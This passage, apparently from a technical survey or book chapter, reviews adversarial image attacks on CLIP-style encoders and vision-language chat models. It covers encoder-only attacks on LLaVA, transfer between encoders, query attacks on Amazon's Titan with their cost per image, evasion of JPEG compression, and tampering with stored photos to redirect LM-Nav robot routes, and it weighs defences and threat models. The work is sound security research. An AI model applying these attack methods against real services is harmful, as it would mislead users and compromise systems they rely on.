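The argument about shared embeddings fails when a component uses a different output of the encoder. A vision transformer computes a list of numbers, called patch features, for each patch of the image, as well as a single embedding of the whole image. Many chat models, including LLaVA, use the patch features. An image can match the embedding of a church while its patch features still represent a parachute.

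Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, attacked three chat models using only the models' CLIP image encoder, without access to the language model or the user's question. Their search moves the patch features as far as possible from their original values, which disrupts the image information the chat model receives without steering it toward any particular content. The table shows averages for the three models, with 500 altered images per task.

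| Task | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | Loss at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs (COCO, caption score) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Reading text in pictures (TextVQA, accuracy) | 33.3% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 75.7% |
| Answering general questions (VQAv2, accuracy) | 66.2% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 45.2% |

The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a description matches descriptions written by people. Performance fell less in question answering than in captioning, and Mei and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the user's words when answering questions. The language model's attention to the question averaged 0.47 in question answering, compared with 0.35 for the instruction in captioning. Some of the remaining correct answers may also be guesses that don't require the picture.

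They then compared the two possible targets of the search in one model, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. At a budget of 4/255, searching on the patch features reduced the model's caption score from 115.5 to 7.1, while searching on the single summary reduced it to 25.5. The search on the summary still lowered the score greatly because the same network computes both the summary and the patch features.

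Mei and colleagues also derive a limit on how much of the disturbance carries over. Let Δ be the change in the features that reach the language model, and *n* the number of patches. If both searches disturb their own targets equally, then

$$
\frac{\lVert\Delta_{\text{summary}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{patches}}\rVert}\le\frac{3+\epsilon}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{3}{16}\approx 0.19
$$

for an encoder with 256 patches, where ε is a small correction. The search on the summary thus passes on less than a fifth of the disturbance. The formula doesn't predict the loss of accuracy, which was much closer between the two searches than this ratio suggests.

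These experiments measure how badly the descriptions deteriorate, but they do not show whether matching an image of a parachute to the embedding of a church would make LLaVA describe a church. That is harder than making a description worse, because LLaVA uses patch features that the search has not matched.

### Encoders that the search has not seen

An attacker without a model's weights can run the search on a public encoder and hope that the altered image also misleads the target model. This is called transfer. Salman and colleagues' results for CLIPSeg and other models don't measure transfer, because they ran a new search for each model.

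Zhang and colleagues altered images for one encoder, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and measured how often another encoder gave them the chosen label. AudioCLIP is a model for images, text and sound built on a CLIP encoder that uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

| Encoder used in the search | ImageBind | OpenCLIP, transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
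| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP encoders | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The perfect transfer between ImageBind and OpenCLIP is expected because ImageBind's image encoder is a frozen OpenCLIP transformer. The AudioCLIP figures come from a partly trained version that is still close to the original CLIP, and the altered images did not transfer to the fully trained version. Images altered to get a chosen label from one encoder therefore got that label from another only when the two were closely related. The last row shows that a single image can mislead two quite different encoders if the search uses both. Comparing the answers of several encoders therefore makes a system safer only as long as an attacker has access to neither those encoders nor their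 close relatives.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon whose weights are not public. About 3% of their altered images worked on Titan without further changes. The success rate rose to 42% when they refined the images using an average of about 18,000 queries to Titan per image. At Amazon's price, this cost about $1.08 per image, so the number of queries a service allows may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

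Transfer is much easier when any error will do. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single pattern that disrupts CLIP encoders when added to any image, with a budget of 12/255. They tested it on nine encoders that had played no part in the search, including a SigLIP model. Their "success rate" is the share of the original score that is lost:

$$
\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{score on unaltered images}-\text{score on altered images}}{\text{score on unaltered images}}
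$$

On ImageNet, a pattern made with one encoder had a success rate of 31.2%. A pattern made with a pool of 64 encoders had a rate of 63.4%, which would reduce an accuracy of 70% to about 26%. Over eight sets of images, the average rates were 48.4% and 75.6%. The pattern from the larger pool also lowered the scores of four chat models by 4% to 67%, depending on the model and the task. Encoders with different designs and training data therefore share some weaknesses. However, people may well notice a pattern of 12 grey levels.

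Mei and colleagues found that transfer also depends on whether the encoder used in the search had adversarial training. They altered images with a budget of 16/255, using either the original CLIP encoder or FARE, a version trained to resist small changes. They then gave the images to chat models with other encoders.

| Chat model | Loss of caption score, images altered for the original CLIP | Loss of caption score, images altered for FARE |
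|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 43% | 91% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 6% | 33% |
| Qwen-VL | 5% | 27% |

They explain that a search can fool the original CLIP by altering fragile details specific to that encoder. FARE ignores many of these details, so the search has to alter features that other encoders also use. Whatever the cause, poor transfer from one ordinary encoder is weak evidence that a private model is safe.

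### From the camera to the model

Even an attacker with the right weights may not control the pixels that reach the encoder. JPEG compression, which most websites and phones apply to photographs, discards fine detail. It reduced the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' altered images on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. But when their search accounted for compression, 88% of the images got the target label after being compressed. A test that applies JPEG only to finished images therefore measures how well compression stops an attacker who did not expect it.

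Zhang and colleagues also compared the embedding of each image with that of a processed copy. A similarity near 1 means the processing hardly changed the embedding.

| Processing | Unaltered images | Altered images | Images altered to survive JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Blur | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Geometric shift or distortion (affine) | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
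| Left-right flip | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Change of perspective | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The ordinary altered images matched the target much less closely after every kind of processing. The images optimized to survive JPEG compression also held up better under blur, flips and changes of view, even though the optimization included only compression. The table does not show which labels the classifier gave the processed images, so images whose embeddings moved away from the target may still have been misclassified.

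Developers can also add a processing step on purpose. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to redraw each image several times, then combine the results for the redrawn versions. They report that this cuts the success of such attacks on ImageBind to near zero. As with JPEG, a tester should include the generative model in the search before relying on that figure.

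Resizing has a similar effect. Salman and colleagues note in *Unaligning Everything* that the models resize every input to 224 by 224 pixels, and conclude that their method works at any original resolution. This holds if the search alters the resized image and the model receives that version. If a service halves the width and height of an uploaded picture, it may average each block of four pixels into one. Averaging removes a pattern that raises two of the four by 4 grey levels and lowers the other two by 4, but not one that raises all four. The tester should save the altered image at the size users would upload and send it through the whole service.

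When someone prints an altered image and photographs it, the printer shifts the colours, the lens blurs the picture, the viewing angle changes, and the camera adds noise. Changes of one or two grey levels are small compared with most of these effects, so an attacker who works through a camera would probably need larger, visible patterns.

### Altered images in a robot's map

Members of the Salman group tested a system in which the altered pixels do reach the encoder intact. Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, studied LM-Nav, which plans a robot's route from written instructions. Its map consists of places, each with two stored photographs. A language model extracts the landmarks from the instructions, such as "a stop sign", and CLIP estimates the probability *P* that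 each place *v* shows landmark *l*ᵢ. LM-Nav then computes the best score *Q* for being at *v* after visiting the first *i* landmarks:

$$
Q(i,v)=\max\Big\{\,Q(i-1,v)+P(v\mid l_i),\ \ \max_{w}\big[Q(i,w)-\alpha D(v,w)\big]\Big\}
$$

The first option is to count *v* as the next landmark. The second is to travel to *v* from a neighbouring place *w*, with a penalty that grows with the distance *D*.

The researchers changed only the stored photographs. They altered some along their chosen route to match the landmark descriptions, and altered competing photographs elsewhere to lower their scores. The mean PSNR was 43 dB for image targets and 40 dB for text targets, equivalent to RMS changes of about 1.8 and 2.4 grey levels. These changes are small, though larger than the typical 1.1 levels in the ImageBind test.

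| Result | Larger map (278 places) | Smaller map (241 places) |
|---|---|---|
| Route changed | 100% | 100% |
| Altered places accepted as the landmarks | 91.7% | 79.9% |
| Overlap with the route the researchers wanted | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Route ended at the place they had chosen | 90% | 30% |

The percentages are rough because they come from ten routes on each map. It was easy to change the route but hard to control where it ended. LM-Nav adds up the scores of all the landmarks, so an altered place from earlier in the route sometimes scored higher than the intended destination.

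A robot collected the photographs, but Islam and colleagues ran the route planning on a workstation and report no trial with a physical robot. Their experiment shows that altered map files can change a plan, but leaves open whether a robot would complete the false route or whether altered objects in the street would have the same effect. They mention such objects as a possible extension.

The attack also requires permission to change the map. Someone with that permission could simply swap photographs or delete places, though an operator might notice. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, would reveal even an invisible change if the operator kept the original checksum out of the attacker's reach. Islam and colleagues instead propose a detector that measures how far faint noise moves a photograph's embedding. It distinguished altered photographs from originals with 96.3% accuracy.

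### Which attackers need small changes

Islam and colleagues conclude that developers must test thoroughly for such vulnerabilities, because vision-language models are entering robots and cars, where errors can harm people. Six years earlier, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had questioned the security argument for such tests in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

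They point out that most attackers have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border to avoid automatic detection, because the viewers only want to see the fight. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Some attackers can submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures makes this easier.

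Gilmer and colleagues show the danger of testing only small changes. They examined a handwritten-digit classifier that was the best available at resisting limited pixel changes. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, its accuracy fell to 0%. They could also cause an error by drawing a random line across the picture, which took a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the model.

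Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, partly disagrees. He argues that ordinary test error is also a poor guide to security, because attackers care whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The altered images for ImageBind meet the first two conditions for anyone with its weights, and the transfer studies show that they partly meet the third. He also values small-change tests as basic research that may later help security.

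Goodfellow's proposal is to weigh ordinary and robust accuracy by how often an attacker is likely to be present. Let *A* be ordinary accuracy and *R* robust accuracy, with the subscript 0 for the ordinary model and 1 for the resistant one. If the resistant model has lower ordinary but higher robust accuracy, it makes fewer errors overall when the share *q* of altered images exceeds

$$
q^*=\frac{A_0-A_1}{(A_0-A_1)+(R_1-R_0)}
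$$

The earlier scores for the original CLIP and ΔCLIP, which was adversarially trained from the start, give very different thresholds across datasets. On ImageNet, ΔCLIP is better if more than about 3% of the images are altered within 4/255. On satellite images, the share must exceed 83%. On car models, ΔCLIP is better at any share. The calculation counts all errors equally and assumes that the measured robust accuracies are close to the true ones.

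The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An attacker who is allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so a failure at 4/255 counts against a classifier under either set of rules, provided the altered pixels reach the classifier intact. A classifier that passes the test may still fail against an attacker who makes larger changes.

Islam and colleagues are right that the failures matter for services that accept image files from strangers and use a public encoder or a very similar one. For example, a seller in an online shop with image search could upload a photograph that looks normal to customers but has the embedding of a more popular product. The seller has a reason to keep the change small, because customers see the picture too. The shop should test its search with altered images that have gone through its own resizing and compression.

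Gilmer and colleagues are right to question the search for invisible changes when attackers control the scene but not the image file. Their example is a stop sign that a self-driving car has to recognise. An attacker can cover the sign or knock it over, which works in any light, from any angle and at any image size. The car must cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them over. Trials with covered, turned and missing signs are therefore more informative for the car than a search for invisible changes.
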